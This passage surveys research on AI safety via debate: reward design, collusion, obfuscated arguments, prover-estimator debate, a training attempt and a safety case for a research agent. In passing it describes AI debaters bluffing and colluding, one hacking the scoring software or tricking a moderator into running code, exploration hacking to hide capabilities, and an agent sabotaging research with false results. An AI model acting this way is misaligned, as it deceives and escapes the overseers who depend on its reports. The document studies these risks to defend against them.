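The rule also helps against lies that are hard to refute, because Bob may know where the error is without being able to prove it to the judge. If he can point to a specific error in 60% of the lies with an *r* of 0.05, those lies win 40% of the time instead of 95%. These figures depend on the judge rejecting most checks that a bluffing opponent invents, which the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment often failed to do.

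## Paying debaters to concede: the 2020 argument over zero-sum rewards

Asking Bob for a specific check makes bluffing harder, but it doesn't give him a reason to concede when he knows Alice is right. Conceding scores the same as losing, as it did in the 2018 game, so he is better off inventing an objection that has even a small chance of fooling the judge.

In December 2020, Abram Demski proposed new scores that are not zero-sum and would make conceding the better choice. In July of that year, Vojtěch Kovařík, co-author of the 2019 model of an unsure judge, had argued that debate stops working without zero-sum rewards. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned Demski's reasons in a long exchange below Demski's essay.

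### A score for every statement

Demski's essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, assumes that somebody could explain to the judge what is wrong with any bad argument, including a bad rebuttal. The question is how to make debaters avoid arguments that their opponent can rebut.

One debater opens with a proposal. The two then take turns until neither has anything to add or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, on the assumption that nothing will defeat the new statement later. The scores are:

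- +1 for a statement that seems to defeat the opponent's last argument decisively
- −2 for the opponent whose argument it defeats
- 0 for conceding or for saying something unconvincing

If Bob's objection leaves the judge unsure, Bob therefore gains no reward and Alice loses none. The judge doesn't have to treat an undecided claim as either proven or refuted.

In Demski's example, a person has found $100 and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would hardly touch the doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, so Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Bob then concedes.

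| Stage of the debate | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has suggested the kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Bob has objected | −2 | +1 |
| Alice has replied | −1 | −1 |
| Bob has conceded | −1 | −1 |

Bob would have finished on 0 if he had conceded straight away, so he lost a point by objecting. Alice also finished on −1, even though her proposal survived. The totals don't show whose answer was better, because each statement's score depends on the judge's reaction to it and to the reply.

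Demski saw two advantages in this. First, a debater who has already lost points still has the same reasons to be honest, since nothing they say now affects the earlier losses. With a single verdict at the end, by contrast, a debater who has told one lie has to keep defending it. Second, training can focus on the next statement, without rewarding a debater for manoeuvring into a good position many turns ahead.

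### Why the penalty is two points

Suppose Bob has no honest reply left but can think of a false one that will convince the judge for now. Giving the false reply earns him a point immediately. Let *p* be the chance that the debate stops before Alice can answer, and suppose she always shows that the reply is false if she gets a turn.

If losing an argument cost one point, Bob's average gain from bluffing would be 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*. If the debate has any chance of stopping, this is more than the 0 he gets for conceding. With a two-point penalty, his average is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative when *p* is below one half. If the debate stops after 10% of statements, a bluff earns an average of 0.1 under the smaller penalty and loses an average of 0.8 under the larger one.

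Alice may not always find the answer. If she rebuts the bluff with probability *q* when she has the chance, Bob's average becomes

1 − 2(1 − *p*)*q*.

With *p* at 10%, he should bluff unless *q* is above about 56%.

The same formula covers an honest rebuttal, because a liar may have a convincing reply to that too. If Alice has lied and has more than a 56% chance of convincingly answering Bob's rebuttal, Bob does better by conceding to the lie. The scores therefore help only if opponents can usually answer bluffs but usually can't answer honest objections. This calculation ignores what either debater might gain or lose on later turns. Demski's rough estimate was that lying had to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, this would have to hold even when comparing the easiest lie with the hardest true rebuttal.

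### Why Kovařík wanted zero-sum rewards

In Kovařík's argument, which Demski quotes in full, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

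Kovařík doesn't give the debater's odds of winning before the flaw comes up. Suppose the debater has a 50% chance of winning by keeping quiet, and a 55% chance after pointing out the flaw if the judge isn't confused. Pointing it out then leads to a win 49.5% of the time, a loss 40.5% and a confused judge 10%. If a win is worth 1 and confusion counts as a draw worth ½, pointing out the flaw raises the debater's average score from 0.5 to 0.545. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, it lowers the average to 0.495.

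On this reading, a debater with less than a 45% chance of winning would still mention the flaw. Debaters who are level or ahead would keep quiet about it because of the joint penalty, and they may be ahead because the opponent's proposal is bad.

Kovařík thought the problem was more general. Whenever the debaters' rewards aren't fully opposed, they may have to choose between exposing flaws and protecting their combined reward. Kovařík suggested testing any change to the rules by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people.

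Demski's scores give such people a reason to cooperate. When one debater successfully rebuts the other, the first gains one point and the other loses two, so their combined score falls by one. Two debaters who never challenge each other lose nothing. Demski compared the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by doing the other more harm. Debaters can also resign to avoid further losses, and a debater who distrusts the opponent has good reason to resign early.

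Two honest debaters would also resign early, though, because neither would have anything to object to. Developers couldn't easily tell whether a short debate came from honesty, fear or collusion, and the debaters would get little practice at exposing lies.

### Collusion

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They objected that nobody has a definition of honesty to score by. The debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together, and the judge would reward them both, so exposing false statements requires an opponent who gains from doing so.

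Debaters might also remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best way to play a zero-sum game, because a debater can do at least as well by treating every debate as a separate game. But shared rewards can make favours worthwhile. Alice might ignore Bob's mistake in one debate if she expects him to ignore hers in a later one.

Zero-sum scores don't rule out collusion if the debaters can interfere with the scoring. Alice might break into the software that runs the debate and set it to award both debaters a win forever. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but he would do so only if he preferred an ordinary win to the one she offered. *The “AI Debate” Debate* suggests putting the human moderator in a closed box and ending the debate when the moderator leaves. If a debater then tricked the moderator into going out to run some code, the debate would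 end before the code could affect the result.

Demski agreed with Kovařík that penalizing both debaters for an unclear debate would discourage honest objections. He was less worried about collusion, and thought people who raised it were treating the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate effects, a debater gets no reward for sparing an opponent who might later do the same. He accepted that a model might still develop goals that led it to collude, and said developers would need other methods to prevent this.

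He also thought that non-zero-sum debate would work better with a lie detector. If developers could see from a model's internal activity that it was lying, they could penalize every lie, since his rules allow both debaters to be honest. In ordinary debate, he argued, the second debater has to defend a falsehood when the first has given the right answer, so the same penalty might stall training. This is only a problem if the debaters have to disagree, and in the 2018 game they may give the same answer.

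### Letting the judge say "I don't know"

Shah wondered whether some of Demski's difficulties came from requiring the judge to pick a winner. The judge could instead say "I don't know", and the debaters would either get nothing or split the reward. If judges endorsed only answers they could check, Shah thought, a single statement from one debater would be enough for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify.

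Withholding the reward and sharing it can have different effects. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, giving each debater 0 is a draw. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, giving each debater 0 means both lose, which is the arrangement Kovařík warned about. Giving each half a point avoids this but still rewards stalling.

Some experiments have not offered the judge this choice. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to choose between Alice and Bob even in a version without a critic. In that version, Bob never appeared in the transcript and won if Alice's answer was wrong.

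Demski objected that a judge can say "I don't know" only after noticing that they don't know. He imagined a person who asks an AI system for a short route through a set of cities and approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. The example is deliberately silly, but people do make confident mistakes of this kind. A debater who makes only one statement would learn to use those words. Shah accepted this and suggested that the judge should never approve an argument without first asking for the best rebuttal to it.

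Later in the exchange, they discussed a true claim that nobody can prove. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. Demski said that if Alice just answered "fish", Bob could fairly point out that she had given no argument, and should earn points for it. Shah thought the honest answer was that nobody can tell, or that one can only guess from what ancient Greeks usually ate. If Bob disputes this, Alice can challenge him to give a better answer.

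When Bob fails, the judge can conclude that the question is unanswerable, provided that a capable debater would have found any evidence that existed, but can't conclude that Plato didn't eat fish. Bob's failure is informative about whether evidence exists because *v* is high for the claim "I can show what Plato ate", while *v* is close to zero for the claim about the fish.

### When arguments come to an end

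Demski abandoned zero-sum rewards mainly because a losing debater might be able to keep arguing indefinitely. He suspected that almost any argument has a reply that will convince the judge for a moment. If so, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, can keep overturning each other's arguments, and whoever speaks last wins. If Bob is losing, refusing to concede gives him a roughly even chance of winning, while conceding guarantees a loss.

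Shah replied that wanting to win this way doesn't make it possible. If an honest argument eventually reaches a point that nobody can convincingly dispute, and the debate is long enough to get there, the honest debater wins even if Bob keeps bluffing. Honesty is then the only equilibrium strategy for the first debater, so developers can use the first debater's answer.

Demski assumed that an honest debater can always rebut a lie. Shah took this to mean that an honest debater always has something to say. Demski pointed out that an honest debater has nothing to say when the opponent is telling the truth. He came to accept that zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, but called it very weak. Bob has no reason to prefer conceding to lying if he expects to lose either way, and he prefers to lie if there is any chance that Alice will miss the flaw in his reply.

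Demski also described how a debater might avoid reaching the end of an argument. Alice says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into smaller steps. Bob says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob says that he doesn't know, but that his own argument proves one must be. If she attacks his claim that 2 + 3 is 6, he can derive it from 2 + 4 being 7, and so on without end. A judge would see through this example, but might miss the same trick in a subject they didn't understand.

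Shah preferred rules that require each debater to attack the other's claims. Bob would then have to dispute one of the few steps in Alice's argument. Demski accepted that honesty would win under this condition, but noted that the rules of Barnes and colleagues didn't guarantee it. Those rules let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, so the debate could still move to Bob's endless argument. Shah answered that the debaters could explore both arguments, which would take about twice the work.

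### What no scoring rule can do

Shah also found a serious problem with the two-point penalty. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob knows an honest rebuttal, but he also knows that Alice can answer it with another convincing lie, and he would then lose two points. So he concedes, and the lie goes unchallenged. Under zero-sum rewards, he would at least have objected. Demski agreed that this was "really bad."

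Shah argued that if every argument, including honest ones, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters learn what to say from the judge's reactions, and in this worst case true and false statements both convince the judge until the next reply. So for any honest strategy, another strategy that includes some lies scores just as well.

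Shah suspected that debaters in this situation would settle into either a pattern where the first says anything at all and the second concedes, or one where they contradict each other until the debate stops. The argument also applies to default rules for undecided claims, since these too depend on what the judge finds convincing.

Demski agreed that nothing would separate honesty from dishonesty for sufficiently clever debaters. He still hoped that convincing rebuttals would be easier to find for lies than for the truth. Debaters might then learn to be honest first, and stay honest because small steps towards lying would produce only bad lies. However, this honesty would result from the training process, not from the equilibrium of the game.

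The side that is right often has more evidence to choose from, and a judge can sometimes exploit this advantage too. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Each economist must submit four real cases, which the politician can check. One has 32 cases available and the other has eight, so both can easily produce four, and the politician learns nothing when they do.

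Under one of the rules that Heckett and Conitzer analyse, the judge ranks all possible submissions at random in advance, and the debater with the higher-ranked submission wins. An economist with 32 cases can make 35,960 sets of four, while one with eight can make only 70. The economist with fewer cases therefore wins only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% if each submitted a single case.

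Ranking every possible set would be impractical, but the politician might use an arbitrary preference, such as favouring countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit this preference. Shah's limit doesn't apply here, because the two sides differ in how many arguments they can make. But the judge must be able to check each case, and the method fails if the wrong side has just as many cases.

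### What Demski and Shah conceded

Demski added a note to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* after the exchange. He had introduced the two-point penalty to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. He now thought that if a debater can argue forever, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and changing the penalty doesn't help. If a dishonest debater eventually runs out of lies, zero-sum debate may work without the penalty. He admitted that he hadn't given "much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring".

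Shah accepted that debaters in practice might fail to find the honest answer and discover that making something up gave them a better chance of winning. He also withdrew his claim about factored cognition that if every dishonest argument has a rebuttal, every correct answer must have a supporting argument that people can check piece by piece. Plato's lunch is a counterexample, because an answer can be true without anyone having an argument for it.

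Theorists have continued to use zero-sum rewards. For instance, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) includes them in its definition of a debate. Some researchers have tried cooperation for other purposes. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two models towards the shared goal of producing safe responses without refusing too many requests.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared competitive and cooperative debates about whether another model's answer contained an error. The cooperative debaters were told to add missing evidence, check their own claims and accept correct points from the other side. The competitive debaters more often made up evidence and sounded too confident. Across four pairs of models, cooperative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate on a 100-point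 measure of error detection. When the two models were about equally good, cooperative debate also beat the better model working alone, but only by two to three points.

A third version, in which the models tried to reach a consensus, was less successful. A strong model often gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one. Rewarding concessions without checking whether the debater was right to concede risks the same result.

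Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperation can do better than the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, in which the debaters' messages give the judge no information. The proof assumes that each cooperative debater's reward is the amount of information its message gives about the true answer. Developers can't calculate that reward for a question they can't answer, which is the difficulty Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. The experiment avoided this difficulty by instructing the models to cooperate instead of training them on a shared reward, so it doesn't test whether training on such a reward would lead them to collude.

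## Arguments too long for either debater to check: 2020 to 2026

Demski and Shah worried about debates in which every statement has a convincing reply. A debate can also fail when Bob has no reply. He may know that Alice's conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake because her argument is too long for either of them to check. If the judge accepts claims that nobody has refuted, Alice wins with a lie. This is the most serious problem with giving the claimant the benefit of the doubt.

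### Errors spread too thinly to find

Barnes and colleagues described this problem in early 2020, using an example about counting. Suppose the question is how many numbers in a very long range have a certain property. The debaters can count exactly over short stretches, but can only estimate the count for longer ones. They happen to know that the exact total for the whole range is 50,000. (The figures here are invented.)

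Alice claims 50,008. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and her best estimates are 25,010 and 24,990. These add up to 50,000, eight too few, so she adds four to each and claims 25,014 and 24,994.

Bob knows that at least one of these counts is wrong. But his own estimates for the halves could easily be off by more than four, so he can't tell which one and has to guess. Whichever half he picks, Alice's count for it is too high by about four on average, and the debate no longer covers the other four errors. She then splits the half he picked in the same way and adds about two to each part.

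Each guess discards about half of the remaining errors, so after three guesses about one of eight errors is left. If many more than three splits remain, Alice's count is probably correct by the time the debaters reach a stretch short enough to check. Twenty splits divide the range into about a million pieces. If eight of those pieces contain an error, Bob reaches one of the eight about once in 131,000 debates.

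In the 2018 search for a single prime number, about twenty splits were enough to expose any false total. But Bob in that example had unlimited computing power and always knew which half was wrong.

Barnes ran into the same difficulty while playing both debaters on a physics puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. The honest debater was confident the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest debater used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

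A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler, but Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one small claim rather than on a comparison of two long arguments.

### Obfuscated arguments

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often deliberately make arguments too long for either debater to check. They called these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps contains the error. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

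They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The honest debater says that the number has factors, and supports this with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.
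- Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint by saying that the proof of the test must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks one step of either argument will almost certainly find that step correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Here *r* is high for the proof and close to zero for the claims about factors, so the lack of a refutation supports only the proof.

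This distinction was harder to make in the researchers' physics debates, where they found they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. In their general method, the debater picks a supporting claim that is relevant, sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

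Honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of one, and it already had around 30 parts. Many of these, if wrong, could each have undermined the whole argument. The biggest disagreement at the end of a branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

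One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to explain. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to prove this to a judge.

### Why the opposite default doesn't help

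If the opponent won these debates instead of the claimant, Bob could defeat any long argument, including a true one, by saying that it contains an error he can't find.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and, if it is false, one of them is wrong, but it isn't known which. The judge can check only one step, which is never enough to verify the whole argument, so *v* is zero. If neither debater can point to the error, the judge has to pick a step at random, so *r* is 0.001.

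| Who gets undecided claims | Alice wins with a true argument | Alice wins with a false argument | Gain from telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 100% | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Opponent | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Split equally (average reward) | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 |

In the earlier examples, choosing the right default greatly increased the reward for honesty, but no default works here because *v* and *r* are both close to zero. The judge needs either more information or a different kind of debate.

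Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw. An argument can meet this condition by being short, or by having a conclusion that is wrong only if many steps are wrong. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, a judge has to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding it. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of the steps are faulty, 22 random checks are enough for a 90% chance of finding a flaw.

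They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed making both debaters write their complete arguments in advance and letting each quote the other's. The reply was that this would work only if the arguments were short enough to write down.

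In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a mathematical version of this approach called doubly-efficient debate. As in the million-gate circuit example, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only a step that Bob disputes.

The 2018 theorem about PSPACE let the honest debater use unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem directly, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these savings for both the debaters and the judge.

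Because Bob has the complete argument in front of him, he doesn't have to guess which half of a vague claim contains the error.

#### When the judge's answers vary

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system, Alice, searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws and combines the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement, and some reviewers will be stricter than others.

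Alice therefore predicts how people would answer. She might say there is a 75% chance that a reviewer would call a particular study flawed. The debaters then draw an answer at random, with a 75% chance of "flawed", and Alice continues from whichever answer is drawn. To prevent either debater from rigging the draw, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part. The result is random if at least one debater picked its number at random. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither can adjust its number to the other's.

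If Bob thinks Alice's estimate of 75% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%. So when people disagree about a study, the judge only has to check Alice's prediction of how many would call it flawed, without having to treat it as either flawed or sound.

The theorem requires that small errors in these predictions don't add up to a large error in the final answer. If each prediction is wrong by up to one percentage point, the probability that the final answer is "yes" must change by less than *K* points, for some number *K*. If this condition holds, Alice wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true and at most 40% when it's false, as long as the debater on the right side plays honestly. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more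 reliable.

The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. Even when *K* is 1, the published version has the judge check a disputed prediction to within 1/600, which takes millions of samples. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the judge's work needn't grow with the length of the argument than as a practical method.

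It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

#### Why shorter arguments bring the problem back

An AI system may reach an answer in far fewer steps than it would need to explain it to a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the doubly-efficient debate paper, considers letting Alice write only the short version and expand a step when Bob objects to it. If the short version has 1,000 steps, each takes 1,000 steps to explain, and Bob objects to one, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

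But Bob can no longer check everything. Alice may fill her short version with claims that neither of them can settle, such as "this number has no factor in this interval", and Bob won't know which one to ask her to expand.

The essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. For example, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy confidently says no and Bob knows there is one, he has shown that her claims about factors are unreliable.

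This works only if Alice can't tell the test questions from real ones, and Bob can create questions whose answers he knows. The essay gives a counterexample from cryptography, a type of puzzle where it is hard to create even one instance with a known solution. A commenter noted that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice's original claim only if the test question was about as hard as the original one, and nobody had found a useful way to define that precisely.

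### Letting Bob state his uncertainty

In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to choose which part of Alice's argument to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes this choice. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

The debate works as follows:

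1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim. He also says how they depend on each other, for example that two of them can't both be true.
4. The rules compare Bob's original estimate with the one that his new estimates imply. Alice gains the difference on average if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
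5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 5 for it.
6. When the remaining claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it's true, and the rules compare Bob's last estimate with that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Bob gives the last claim a 70% chance of being true, and Alice says that this is too low. If the judge finds the claim true, she gains 0.3. If the judge finds it false, she loses 0.7. If the real chance is *t*, her average gain is

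0.3*t* − 0.7(1 − *t*) = *t* − 0.7.

She therefore profits only if the chance is above 70%. If Bob's estimate is right, she gains nothing on average by disputing it in either direction. Bob can be unsure without losing the point, and the penalty for a bad estimate depends on how far off it is.

#### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick one to challenge, so Alice wins nine times out of ten.

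Now Bob can give the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and say that exactly one subclaim is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she breaks even on average. She also gets no starting reward, because Bob first estimated that her answer had no chance of being right.

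Alice can't gain because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she did, she could pick a subclaim she knew to be true and collect 0.1. To prevent this, the proof allows Bob slightly more computing power than Alice, so that his estimates can account for what she knows.

Nobody has to treat an undecided subclaim as true or false in the middle of the debate, but the protocol needs a yes-or-no verdict on the small claim at the end. If the judge can't decide that claim, for example because it is about a coin that stays covered, the protocol needs a default rule.

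### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion and all ten of her subclaims are true. Bob again gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%. His estimate for the conclusion is wrong by 100 percentage points, but his estimate for each subclaim is wrong by only ten. Spreading his error over ten subclaims makes the penalty for being caught on any one of them much smaller.

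To compensate, the protocol raises the stakes by a fixed factor each round, so Alice can recover her earlier losses when she finally catches Bob. Developers must choose this factor in advance and make it large enough for the argument.

This leads to the paper's stability condition, which is that small errors about the subclaims must not cause a large error about the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being different from what Alice says. If the conclusion then can never have more than a 4% chance of being different, the argument is stable with a factor *ρ* (rho) of 4.

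Alice's ten-part argument has a *ρ* of 10 because each part is essential. If exactly one part is wrong, and all ten are equally likely to be the wrong one, the conclusion is certain to fail even though each part has only a 10% chance of error.

The paper compares this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, about a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust this kind of argument after random checks, because a few errors can't change the conclusion.

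A high *ρ* also slows training. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is roughly *ρ* raised to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is around 64 debates for the drug studies and around 1,000 for the ten-part argument.

The protocol rejects any argument that isn't stable enough for the chosen factor, even a true one, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In effect, the "opponent wins" default applies to these arguments. But Alice needs only one stable argument for her conclusion, so training rewards her for looking for one. If she has written a program, for instance, she can supply enough tests that Bob's doubts about any single test don't matter much.

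Mathematical proofs often depend on every step. The paper suggests that future debates could require computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help only if most important questions fit one of these two types.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice has a sufficiently stable argument and can correctly answer all of its subclaims, she can earn at least a certain reward, whatever Bob does. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so Alice can't profit from unstable arguments for false claims.

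Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's, but the bound on how much it needs grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split. Alice therefore has to split her claims into a few parts at a time.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but developers can't use the proof's method to find it. That method repeatedly corrects Bob's estimates by comparing them with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

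The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to continue with. At the end, larger models standing in for the human judge checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

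The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a small model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. They trained the estimator to minimize its squared error. For example, if the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0.7, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, and if it gives 0.5, the squared error is 0.25. They updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round.

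Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one round to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the passage.

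Guan and Hou concluded that an equilibrium can exist even when ordinary training can't reach it. They argued that scale wasn't the only reason for the failure, but they also listed small models, short debates and unreliable feedback among the likely causes. Because the prover couldn't produce sensible subclaims, the experiment provides little evidence about whether stronger models would learn the intended strategies. It also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

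The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, where Bob loses exactly what Alice gains and the judge decides only the last claim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on labels for individual subclaims, which developers wouldn't have for questions that people can't check. The estimator failed to improve even with these labels, so the most direct lesson is that a debate needs a competent estimator before its incentives can have much effect. Guan and Hou now recommend training the estimator on clean subclaims first and adding the prover later.

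### What a safety case would still have to assume

In a 2025 paper, Buhl and colleagues worked out what else would have to be true for a developer to rely on a protocol like this. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. They didn't think developers could make a strong case of this kind yet.

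#### The debaters

The developer would have to show that training had brought the debaters close to the best strategies available. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument, to hide it from people. Claims he could have refuted would then go unrefuted, and a judge who relied on his apparent skill would overestimate *r*.

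Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of reliable checks for exploration hacking as a major gap, and suggest several possible checks. In one, developers would keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward hardly fell, they would count this as evidence against exploration hacking.

Step-by-step arguments may also leave out some of what the debaters know. A skilled researcher may recognize from experience that an experiment is promising without being able to prove it. Some false claims may survive because a word changes meaning between subclaims. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

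#### The judge

Random mistakes by the judge should average out during training. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them. In the safety case, the developer therefore has to show that people rarely make systematic mistakes when judging the small final claims. If a model replaces people by predicting their verdicts, the developer also has to show that its predictions are accurate and that the model isn't colluding with the debaters.

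Trial debates on mathematics could provide some evidence of how often judges err, since researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. But judges who do well on mathematics may do worse on other subjects, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One of their suggestions is to let debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge.

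They had no evidence yet that useful research arguments would be stable. If many aren't, the protocol may still be safe, but it will often fail to give an answer.

#### Accepting some errors

Even if all of this worked, debate would limit only how often the agent makes mistakes. Buhl and colleagues therefore confine it to a data centre with no outside connection, where it might work for 12 hours before sending back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They also keep training the agent on debates about its actions while it's in use.

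Before using the paper, the developers would run several debates about it and accept it only if it passed every one. This rule puts the burden of proof on the paper, and it can lead the developers to reject many sound papers. If a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time and the results are independent, it passes ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

Repeating the debates also helps less if the judge makes the same mistake each time. A false paper with a 30% chance of passing one debate would almost never pass ten independent ones. But if it passes because the judge consistently misunderstands a certain kind of claim, it may pass all ten.

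## What happened with real judges and trained debaters: 2023 to 2026

Developers also need to know which mistakes judges consistently make. From 2023, researchers ran debates with humans and weaker AI models as judges. Some also trained the debaters, to see which of these mistakes the debaters would learn to exploit.

### Human judges who stated their confidence

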